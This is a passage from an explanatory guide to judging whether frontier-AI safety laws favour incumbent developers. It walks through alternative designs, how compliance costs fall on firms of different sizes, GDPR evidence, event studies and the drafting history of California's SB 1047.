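Since 1993, American federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) says agencies should also assess the alternatives, including not regulating. Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's 2003 manual for this work, tells agencies to consider other compliance dates, enforcement methods and levels of stringency, as well as different requirements for firms of different sizes. It also tells them to consider setting a result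 for companies to reach instead of prescribing how to reach it, or providing information instead of regulating.

In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the circular with a version that, among other changes, had agencies examine how a regulation's effects are distributed (Shapiro, *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*). The White House's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one, so the 2003 version is the one to use.

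The same order requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, except for regulations issued for national security functions. Agencies therefore have to consider the number of regulations as well as their merits. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, write that the administration has also directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules based on whether a statute requires them, regardless of costs and benefits. An agency that fails to choose a better alternative may therefore be following these instructions rather than yielding to industry influence. Circular A-4 does not bind Congress, so an AI bill may have no official comparison of designs, in which case an outside analyst has to make one.

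The European Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox includes a test for small and medium-sized enterprises, which generally have fewer than 250 employees. Officials identify the smaller businesses that a proposal would affect, consult them and estimate their costs. They then look for other designs or ways to reduce the burden, such as exemptions, simpler reporting or longer deadlines. The test is useful for companies that build products on someone else's model. It can miss a new entrant that is trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company may well have more than 250 employees.

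The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a Competition Assessment Toolkit that is closer to what an analyst of incumbent advantage needs. Its checklist has four questions about a proposed rule:

- Would it limit the number or range of suppliers?
- Would it limit suppliers' ability to compete?
- Would it reduce their incentive to compete?
- Would it limit the choices and information available to customers?

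If the answer to any of them is yes, officials study the rule more closely and look for a less restrictive way to reach the same goal. The first question applies to licences. The third applies to schemes in which an industry helps to regulate itself and to exemptions from competition law, such as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted for certain safety conversations. A yes is not enough to reject a rule, because the checklist measures only the harm to competition. The estimate of protection still has to come from Step 1.

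### How the comparison goes wrong

An advocate can make almost any bill look good by choosing weak alternatives. The sponsor of a licensing bill may compare it only with doing nothing, and an opponent may compare it only with a voluntary code that is assumed to work perfectly. The best protection is to let supporters of each alternative write its strongest version. If the bill's critics say that liability would handle the hazard, the analyst should ask them what kind of liability they mean, what limits it would have, and who would have to prove what.

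The feasibility tests from Step 1 apply to every alternative as much as to the bill. Some alternatives look attractive only because nobody has asked who would run them. Compulsory insurance is an example while insurers can't price the risk, and so is a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Lorica asks whether such a ban would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or only to one whose agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. An enforcer would need an answer before it could tell who was breaking the law.

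Analysts can also leave out the worst outcomes because their probability is uncertain. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) criticises a similar practice in environmental policy, where officials drop a rule's benefits from the analysis when they are uncertain. It recommends using a range of estimates instead. Leaving the benefits out values them at zero, which is usually implausible.

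When even a range is hard to defend, an analyst can calculate how much protection a rule must provide to justify its cost. The 2003 circular recommends this method, called break-even analysis. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Readers can then judge whether the rule is likely to do that much. The method is easy to abuse because a large enough imagined loss will justify any rule. The analyst should therefore assume the same loss for every design, so that differences in the assumed loss don't affect the comparison.

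The hardest mistake to avoid is comparing an ideal design with a real one. A bill that has been through a legislature contains exemptions, compromises and funding gaps, while an alternative in a policy paper has none. Ball's argument against a government regulator has some of this problem. He points out that the federal agency in charge of export controls on AI chips lacks the money to do its work, even though both parties support the policy. Yet he expects private overseers to be amply funded, partly by philanthropists. The evidence about the agency is real, but his private overseers have not yet faced a budget process or a lobbying campaign. A fairer comparison would assume that both designs go through the same bargaining, or that neither does.

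### Private oversight as an alternative

Even so, private oversight deserves a place in the comparison, because it might supply the expertise that government agencies lack.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, it would be immune from injury lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer could stay out and face such lawsuits without the immunity.

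Hadfield's version, which she developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, is compulsory. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make a biological weapon easier to develop than it is with existing non-AI methods. Licensed private regulators would work out how to test for this and would compete for developers as customers. Her precedent is FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Demis Hassabis also took as a model. FINRA makes and enforces rules for its members, but a government agency has to approve the rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield considers competition essential because it would draw investment into better testing methods.

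In Hadfield's proposal, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas in Ball's, the private bodies write the standards and the commission mostly checks that they are competent and not negligent. Hadfield would see Ball's approach as a democratic weakness, since she objects to letting private organisations decide how much risk is acceptable without much public oversight.

Ball's main argument against a central agency is that AI companies and other groups could capture it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI. Any of them could lobby a single powerful regulator to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. Several private overseers with narrow powers would give these groups less to capture.

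But AI companies could capture private overseers too. Lorica compares these overseers to the credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to many shaky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. Competition among overseers can make this worse, because a company that gets a strict assessment can switch to a more lenient overseer.

Both proposals try to deter lax oversight. If a private body is negligent, Ball's commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses its immunity. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax overseer. Hadfield similarly argues that an overseer's market share falls to zero if the government finds that it has failed, and that rivals have an incentive to report one another's false claims. She says the risk of capture is probably no higher with private regulators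 than with public ones, and may be lower.

These safeguards depend on someone noticing the failure. If an overseer is lax about fraud, its clients' customers will soon lose money, and the government can act. But an overseer that is lax about biological weapons may look the same as a strict one for years. The government could tell them apart only by repeating some of the tests, which requires the expertise that private oversight was supposed to supply. Private oversight therefore fits frequent, measurable harms better than rare catastrophes, unless the government keeps enough staff to check the tests itself.

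The market for overseers may also be too small. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an overseer might have two or three clients and be unable to afford losing one. Officials might hesitate to revoke an overseer's licence, because doing so could remove protection from much of the industry at once, including developers that had done nothing wrong.

Hadfield's scheme requires every covered company to engage an overseer, so the fees add to an entrant's costs. Under Ball's, a startup can refuse certification and its costs stay the same, but a certified incumbent is protected from lawsuits that the startup still faces. Ball hopes that some overseers will specialise in startups or open-weight models, which would narrow this gap if certification were cheap enough.

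A legislature could make overseers more independent by assigning them to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry. No developer could then shop for a lenient one. But overseers would no longer compete for clients, and both Ball and Hadfield rely on that competition to keep costs down and improve the tests.

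## Step 3: Work out which firms bear the cost

The comparison in Step 2 requires an estimate of how many entrants each design would deter, which you can't get from the industry's total cost alone. A rule that costs AI developers $100 million a year might take a trivial share of one large company's revenue or put twenty startups out of business.

### Four kinds of cost

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. Writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a model with ten thousand users as for one with ten million. Other costs grow with output, such as paying staff to review suspicious accounts. Together they give the cost of compliance per unit sold:

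Cost per unit = F/q + v

F is the fixed cost, q is the company's output, and v is the variable cost, meaning the extra cost of each unit. Suppose a duty costs $5 million a year plus $2 for every subscriber. A company with 100,000 subscribers pays $52 per subscriber, while a company with 50 million pays $2.10. The smaller company pays more per subscriber only because it spreads the $5 million over fewer subscribers.

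Delay can cost a company more than the paperwork, even though it doesn't show up in a compliance budget. If every developer must wait two months for approval, an incumbent can keep selling its previous model, while a startup with no other product has nothing to sell. If the startup has $18 million in the bank and spends $3 million a month, the wait uses up a third of its money. Delay can also hurt incumbents when a rule covers only the most capable models, because the companies behind them can catch up while they wait.

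The last kind of cost is legal exposure, meaning the fines and lawsuits a company can expect. Which firms it burdens most depends heavily on how the law sets the penalty. Under the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, fines started at 5% of a model's computing costs and rose to 15% for repeat violations, according to *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), so a larger training run meant a larger fine. SB 53 sets a fixed maximum of $1 million per violation, which is 0.17% of revenue for a company that earns $600 million and about 0.003% for one that earns $30 billion.

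### A $5 million duty at three companies

In this invented example, a duty costs each covered company a fixed $5 million a year. Legislators can apply it to every company or exempt those with revenue below $500 million.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | 25% | 0% |
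| Challenger | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Leader | $30 billion | 0.017% | 0.017% |

Without the exemption, the rule would cost the startup a quarter of its revenue, 1,500 times the share the leader pays. The exemption removes that cost entirely but doesn't help the challenger, which pays 50 times the leader's share of revenue either way. Amodei defended SB 53 on the basis of what it spares startups, and a company of the challenger's size could fairly reply that it gets no such relief.

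An exemption also creates a jump in cost at the threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue owes $5 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million of revenue to cover that cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year will pass that point within a month or so, but one that grows by 3% a year has a reason to stay below $500 million. Legislators could make the jump more gradual by phasing the duty in, for example between $500 million and $1 billion.

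Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to have an independent audit every year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

Real duties rarely cost every company the same amount. If the leader releases ten models a year and owes $5 million for each, it pays $50 million, or 0.17% of its revenue. That is still a fifth of the challenger's share of revenue, but the gap is much narrower than in the table. The estimate depends on whether a bill attaches its duties to companies, models or users, so this is worth checking first.

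### When the incumbent comes out ahead

Salop and Scheffman's condition, Δp > ΔAC, assumes that the incumbent's sales stay the same. If the rule also drives some of its rivals' customers to it, the incumbent comes out ahead when the gains from higher prices and from new customers together exceed what it pays to comply:

(Δp × q) + (m × S) > C

Δp is the rise in the market price, and q is the quantity the incumbent already sells. S is the revenue it wins from rivals, m is the share of that revenue it keeps as profit, and C is its cost of complying.

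A purely fixed cost gives a company little reason to raise its price, since it owes the same sum however much it sells. So the incumbent's gain must come mainly from rivals closing, never starting or growing more slowly. If the leader in the example keeps half of any new revenue as profit, it must win $10 million in new sales to recover its $5 million.

Without the exemption, the leader can easily gain the $10 million in sales. If two startups with sales of $20 million each close, it needs only a quarter of their combined sales. With the exemption, the startups survive, and the leader has to take the $10 million from the challenger, or 1.7% of the challenger's sales. That could happen if the challenger hired fewer salespeople to pay for its compliance team, but it isn't guaranteed.

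In either version the sums are tiny for a company with $30 billion in revenue. Such a company probably wouldn't campaign for a law just to make a few million dollars, and its willingness to pay $5 million is hardly proof of public spirit. If it has a commercial motive, it is more likely to want something bigger, such as a licence that a future rival can't get, a long delay, or immunity from lawsuits.

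### Compliance costs by firm size

The formula predicts that the smallest firms pay the most relative to their size, but American payroll data show a different pattern. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation. They applied these scores to wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory work. The average share was 1.34% under their narrowest definition of regulatory work and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax.

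That share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, and then it falls. At its peak, it is about 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small businesses and the fall to fixed costs, because large firms can hand the work to specialists. They found no evidence that inspectors treating firms differently by size played a sizeable part.

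This is good evidence against the common assumption that the smallest firms always bear the heaviest burden, and it suggests that the challenger in the example deserves more attention than it gets. But the data cover only existing firms, so they miss founders who read the rules and gave up. The measure also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and the fees of outside lawyers, which may be a larger share of a startup's costs than of a big company's. The 500-employee peak also can't be assumed to apply to AI, where a company can earn a great deal with a small staff.

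The trade association for German AI companies, KIBV (2026), supported a plan to extend the EU AI Act's help for small companies to the next size up. It argued that companies that have just outgrown the small-business category still face the same problems with compliance and raising capital. KIBV has an interest in arguing this for its members, but the American data suggest the same.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

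The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what companies can do with personal data, on 25 May 2018. Economists have studied it closely, and it is probably the best available precedent for how a demanding technology rule affects competition.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. They scanned more than 27,000 websites repeatedly during 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

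Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. That is still low, partly because they treated many different services as one market. Within advertising alone, the index rose 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

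The vendors' compliance costs may not explain this. A website owner worried about legal risk may feel safer with a well-known vendor. Hospitals and banks could favour well-known AI developers for the same reason after a new safety law. Exempting small developers would not prevent that and could make it worse, because an exempt company would have no audit to show its customers.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration were roughly back to where they had started, though concentration in advertising was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the effect mostly wore off in seven months, because vendor use had been growing before the law and might have ended the year higher still without it. They had no clean control group to check this. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone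 back to their old vendors because nobody punished them, in which case a well-enforced law might have had a more lasting effect.

A second study reports much larger damage. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that new launches fell by 47%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

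The penalties may help explain the developers' caution. The maximum fine is 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. For any company with annual revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €20 million, so a small developer could in theory be fined more than its revenue for the year.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes the finding on exits. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time, and more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, where the same law applied, had no comparable collapse, losing about 8% of its apps before the law and about 10% over the following quarters. The response concludes that Janßen and colleagues mostly measured Google's removals.

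This criticism is persuasive on exits but weaker on entry, because new arrivals also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But entry had started to fall on both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues expected an early fall because developers could see the law coming, but a maturing market would produce much the same pattern. The GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that handle EU residents' data, so it is hard to find unaffected apps for comparison.

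The data stop five quarters after the law took effect, so they cannot show whether entry later recovered. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, but this is a model's projection that assumes entry stays low. Their results also provide little evidence about how much incumbents gained, because most of the apps that left had few users, and fewer apps need not mean more business for the largest developers.

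### Estimates for AI rules

Most published cost figures for AI rules are forecasts, often made by people with a stake in the result. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) supports a proposal to simplify the AI Act. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues that the Act is backfiring, cites a figure from KIBV. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) is by a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models. It is older than the others but comes closest to estimating what the EU's rules cost frontier developers.

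Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, asked several chatbots to read a rule and estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with it. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares some of their answers with official figures. One of those figures is the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate for a Biden administration proposal that would have required developers of advanced models to report every quarter to the bureau, which is in charge of export controls.

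| Who produced the estimate | Rule | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At most €100–500 million a year for all providers, with about €100 million for verification |
| KIBV | EU AI Act | €300,000 a year in operating costs, over €200,000 of it for certification |
| The Future Society | EU AI Act, strictest 2023 proposal for general-purpose models | 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model |
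| Bureau of Industry and Security | Proposed federal reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 for each of 15 companies |
| Rinehart, using chatbots | Same reporting rule | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year |
| Rinehart, using chatbots | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |

The first two rows cover high-risk systems, which the Act singles out for their uses, rather than frontier models as such. A small company that sells a high-risk system may never train a large model, so even within the EU, KIBV's €300,000 is the wrong number to quote against a rule for frontier developers. The €31 billion in The Parliament Magazine's headline and the Commission's figure of at most €500 million a year almost certainly measure different things.

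Some figures are also older than they seem. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate comes from a 2021 study, which predates the EU's final text by three years.

Small choices in the arithmetic can change an estimate substantially. The Commission asked companies how much more compliance would cost if the technical standards for the Act were not ready in time, and calculated an average increase of 34%. One can reproduce that figure by taking the middle of each answer range, treating "over 80%" as exactly 80%, and counting the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Averaging only those who gave a figure yields about 57%, which would raise the projected extra cost from €68–204 million a year to roughly €113–340 million.

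More than half of the savings the Commission expects from its proposal come from ending the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that this duty costs companies an average of up to €1,000 a year and multiplied that by 222,750 companies. The number of companies comes from a survey, but the €1,000 is a guess, as the Commission more or less admits.

Wage rates also affect which firms bear the cost. An estimate that assumes every company has employees who can do the work will understate the burden on those that don't. For one set of Californian privacy rules, the official estimate was 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant instead. At $148 an hour, the same work would cost them $17,760.

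The bureau's figure of 333 hours per company is weak for a different reason. It is based on 15 companies reporting, but the bureau expected anywhere from zero to 15. If only five reported, the same total of 5,000 hours would mean 1,000 hours each. Trade associations told the bureau that the total was far too low, but they had an obvious interest in saying so.

Even the high estimate for the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours, looks modest. At the consultant's rate, that work would cost about $416,000. The June 2025 version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the work would add less than half of one percent to the training cost. The estimate deserves little weight, because nobody has checked the chatbots' answers against a real company's records, and Rinehart himself calls his earlier estimates of this kind "heroic". But the true cost would have to be at least ten times higher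 before paperwork alone kept out a company that could afford the training.

The hours leave out audit fees, the computing cost of safety tests and the cost of a late release, which are more likely to matter. Published figures for the cost of an Illinois audit are hard to find. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, so it doesn't help estimate what developers pay.

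### Whom a rule could exclude

The word "startup" covers companies with very different problems, and a bill can spare some of them while shutting out others.

A startup below the threshold is exempt from the duty, but cautious customers may still avoid it, as websites avoided small vendors in 2018. It may also have duties under another part of the same regime. For example, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should apply to only 5 to 15 companies at a time, according to the policy group interface. The copyright chapter covers every provider of such models, including those that publish them openly.

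A challenger just above the threshold has the full duty but much less revenue than the leaders to pay for it. If a rule does protect the leaders, it most plausibly protects them from this kind of company, since a firm with $600 million in revenue is closer to taking their customers than one with $20 million.

An open-weight developer that gives its model away has fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost, so F/q is high even if millions of people use the model. The developer also can't monitor or recall downloaded copies, and more money may not change that, so a duty to monitor users amounts to a ban on releasing the weights. Legislators may want such a ban if the hazard comes from downloaded copies, but they should then defend it as a ban and not describe it as a reporting requirement.

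Firms that build on other companies' models need to know whose computing power counts towards a law's threshold. SB 53 counts the operations used in initial training, fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Suppose a startup takes an open model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²³ of its own. If a law counts the total against the startup, the startup exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ even though it did less than a thousandth of the computing. The version of the RAISE Act in the same chart also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, but it applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing.

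These firms can also pay indirectly if their supplier passes on its own compliance costs. They are vulnerable when the supplier sells a competing product, because it can raise their costs through its prices. But if the law makes the supplier test its model and share the results, they may save some testing of their own.

An analyst should compare these effects with what would happen without the rule. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Even without the rule, developers have a high F, because training a model costs a great deal, and a low v, because each additional use costs very little. Vipra and Korinek expected much fiercer competition among models behind the frontier.

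If the cost of training has already stopped most potential entrants at the frontier, a rule that applies only there has few left to deter. The same rule with a lower trigger would reach the part of the market where new companies have a realistic chance of competing. Lowering the trigger may therefore harm competition more than making the duty heavier.

### What share prices can reveal

Companies have reasons to exaggerate what a rule will cost them or to keep quiet about what they will gain. Investors lose money if they get it wrong, so economists sometimes look at share prices instead. The method, called an event study, starts with a day on which news about a rule surprised the market. The economist estimates how each company's shares would have moved anyway, given the rest of the market, and subtracts that from how they did move:

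Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a legislature unexpectedly passes a licensing bill. The leading developer's shares rise 2% more than expected and those of a smaller listed rival fall 4%. Shares would move this way if investors thought the licence would raise the rival's costs and send its customers to the leader. If both fell, investors probably saw the bill as an ordinary expense. If both rose on news that legislators had weakened a bill, the whole industry would have gained, as one would expect from corrosive capture.

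An event study measures what investors expect, and they can expect a leading company to gain even if the rule doesn't hold back its rivals. Its shares might rise, for example, because a safety law will make the public more willing to use AI. An event study also doesn't measure whether the public is safer, so use it only to assess incumbent advantage, and use Step 1 to assess whether the rule fits the risk.

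Investors react to news about AI. Vipra and Korinek mention Chegg, an education company whose shares fell 48% after it reported that ChatGPT was affecting its business. The effect of a law is harder to study because laws seldom surprise investors. A bill moves through committees for months, and share prices may already reflect it by the time a governor signs it.

Many of the affected companies also have no share price to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when California passed SB 53, and most of the startups that a rule might exclude are private too. Google's parent company is listed, but it earns most of its money from other businesses. If frontier AI made up a tenth of a company's value and a rule raised the value of that business by 5%, the shares should rise by 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

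No event study of SB 53, the RAISE Act or a similar law has become a standard reference, and it is unclear whether anyone has done a sound one. An unexpected veto or court ruling would be a better opportunity for such a study if it came when several AI developers of different sizes were publicly traded.

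## Step 4: Find out who wrote the text and who changed it

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires intent and action by the industry. Cost estimates and share prices cannot establish these, but drafts of a bill sometimes can, because a bill usually goes through several versions before it passes and companies write to legislators to say what they want changed.

### Matching changes to requests

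Most of the work is bookkeeping:

1. Collect every dated version of the text, from the first draft to the last.
2. Compare each version with the one before it, and list every change to whom the rule covers, what they must do or what happens if they fail.
3. For each change, look for an earlier letter, comment or meeting in which someone asked for it.
4. List the requests that legislators refused.
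5. Find out who else wanted each change and who opposed it.
6. Put the changed text through the six questions from Step 1, and note whether the change weakens a link between the rule and the hazard.

A company that asks for forty changes and gets four will look powerful if the analyst lists only the four, so the list should include the refusals too. The analyst also needs to know who else asked for each change, because legislators may have made it for another group's sake or for reasons of their own. Dates rule out some explanations, since a letter can't have caused a change made before it was sent.

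The evidence is scattered across several kinds of record, and each has gaps. The table describes the American ones.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying disclosures | Which companies lobbied on a bill, and roughly how much they spent | Which clause they wanted changed, and often which side they were on |
| Public-records requests | Letters, emails and meeting notes in an agency's files | Phone calls, passages that officials black out, and all of Congress, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover |
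| Comment dockets | What each commenter told an agency about a proposed rule | Private meetings, and most bills, since Congress need not invite comments |
| Leaked drafts | Text that its authors meant to keep private | Who leaked it and why, and what later drafts changed |

Even official dockets can be incomplete. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues had to file a freedom-of-information request for 146 comments on federal AI policy that were not public.

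A leaked document may also be fake. When a letter from Anthropic about a California bill began circulating online, someone opened a forum discussion with the question *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* Readers could trace the file to the San Francisco Chronicle but no further. A month later, Anthropic sent the governor a second letter that referred to the first and repeated several of its requests, which confirmed that the first was genuine. Anyone working from a leak, including Anthropic's federal bill that leaked in October 2026, should look for similar confirmation.

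### Software that finds copied text

One person can compare the versions of a single bill by eye. For thousands of documents, software has to make the first pass. A common method counts how many characters a program would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other:

Similarity = 1 − (characters inserted + characters deleted) ÷ (combined length of both texts)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. Tran and colleagues treated two comments on the same docket as near-duplicates if they scored above 0.90. They used the method to remove mass campaigns, in which hundreds of people send the same letter with small changes. In one pair, an animation industry worker and a small business owner submitted almost the same text about AI and copyright.

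The best-known use of text matching in American politics is *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The reporters compared nearly a million state and federal bills with model bills written by industry and advocacy groups. Over eight years, legislators introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 became law. The reporters could find only copies of models they had collected, so there were probably more.

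Text matching doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones. In August 2024, California legislators changed the standard in their AI bill from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which is easier for a developer to meet. In a clause of 1,000 characters, that edit leaves a similarity score above 0.99. Matching also misses requests that legislators grant in their own words. Anthropic's letter described most of the changes the company wanted without supplying statutory text. A program comparing the letter with the bill would have found very little, so someone has to read both.

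### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Under its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety protocol, test their models and hire an auditor every year. The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it, so safety advocates probably helped write the original text.

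The California Legislature printed twelve versions of the bill in seven months. On 23 July, when the 3 July version was current, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. It mainly wanted the state to stop deciding what a good safety protocol contains. Developers would write and publish their own, and if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

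The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

| What Anthropic asked for | What legislators did | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited the main civil penalty to harm or imminent risk, but kept court orders for any violation | The hazard and developers' exposure |
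| Count the quality of a protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Agreed | The hazard, through liability |
| Publish protocols instead of filing them with a new state agency | Agreed | The hazard, through outside scrutiny |
| Abolish that agency, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main powers to an existing agency | Mostly exposure |
| Remove references to perjury | Agreed | Exposure |
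| Remove a duty to charge uniform prices | Agreed | Customers and competitors |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original, whichever is more | Set the line at $10 million | Exposure of firms that build on others' models |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | The hazard |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Refused | The hazard |
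| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers and leave out contractors | Mostly refused | The hazard |

The limit on penalties weakened the bill most. If a developer never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the earlier text, by Anthropic's account, would have let the state sue for large penalties before anyone was hurt. Under the final text, the attorney general could still ask a court to order the tests, but could collect the main penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk. For a first violation, that penalty was at most 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing. A penalty of that size might well persuade a careless company to run its tests, but it would hardly matter after an attack that killed thousands of people.

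Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that AI safety is a young field and state officials could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Its own policy had turned out to be full of ambiguities the first time the company applied it to a product. This is a good reason not to prescribe the contents of a protocol, but a weaker reason to rely on liability, since no company could pay for the catastrophes the bill was about.

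Anthropic had proposed to keep allowing enforcement against a developer that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, even before any harm occurred. In the final text, the main penalty applied to such a failure only if harm or imminent risk followed. Legislators were more lenient here than Anthropic had asked, so the difference must come from someone else's objections or their own.

Two of the changes Anthropic won probably made the bill better at reducing the hazard. The earlier text sent protocols and audit reports only to the state, while the amended text would have let outsiders read redacted versions. Courts would also have considered whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models, which would have given developers with weaker protocols a reason to improve them.

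The refusals all concerned things that help the state find out that something has gone wrong (question 5 in Step 1), namely identity checks, fast incident reports and whistleblowers. Legislators made concessions on punishment but kept most of their means of detection.

The pricing clause is the one most relevant to incumbents. It would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices and barred them from anticompetitive pricing. Anthropic correctly called it unrelated to preventing catastrophes, but it might have protected a startup whose supplier also competes with it. Legislators removed it, and the final bill goes straight from section 22604 to section 22606. Nathan Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that startups as well as larger companies had complained about the clause, so its removal is a poor example of incumbents getting their way at startups'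 expense. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had a reason to present the amendments favourably, but nothing in the final text contradicts him here.

Overall, the amendments reduced the burden on every covered developer. If they were a form of regulatory capture, they were closer to the kind that weakens a rule than to the kind that keeps new companies out.

### Who gets the credit

News reports gave Anthropic much of the credit for the changes. The headline of Zeff (2024) was *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote, taking advice from Anthropic*. Wiener told Zeff that he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", and that earlier changes had been for the open-source community. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had sent him a long letter against the bill on 2 August. Democrats in Congress had objected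 on the day of the committee vote, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote again four days later that substantial problems remained. Because so many people were pushing in the same direction, an analyst can say only that Anthropic asked for certain changes and legislators then made them.

Comparing the wrong pair of versions can also mislead. Under the bill described in the committee's June analysis, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The final bill required yearly audits from 2026, but a release no longer depended on the result. Someone who compared only those two texts might attribute this large change to Anthropic. Anthropic didn't mention audits in its July letter, although abolishing the new agency would have removed the body that was to accredit the auditors.

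On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was not certain. It also called the burden feasible "for companies like ours", which is some evidence about incumbents but not about other companies.

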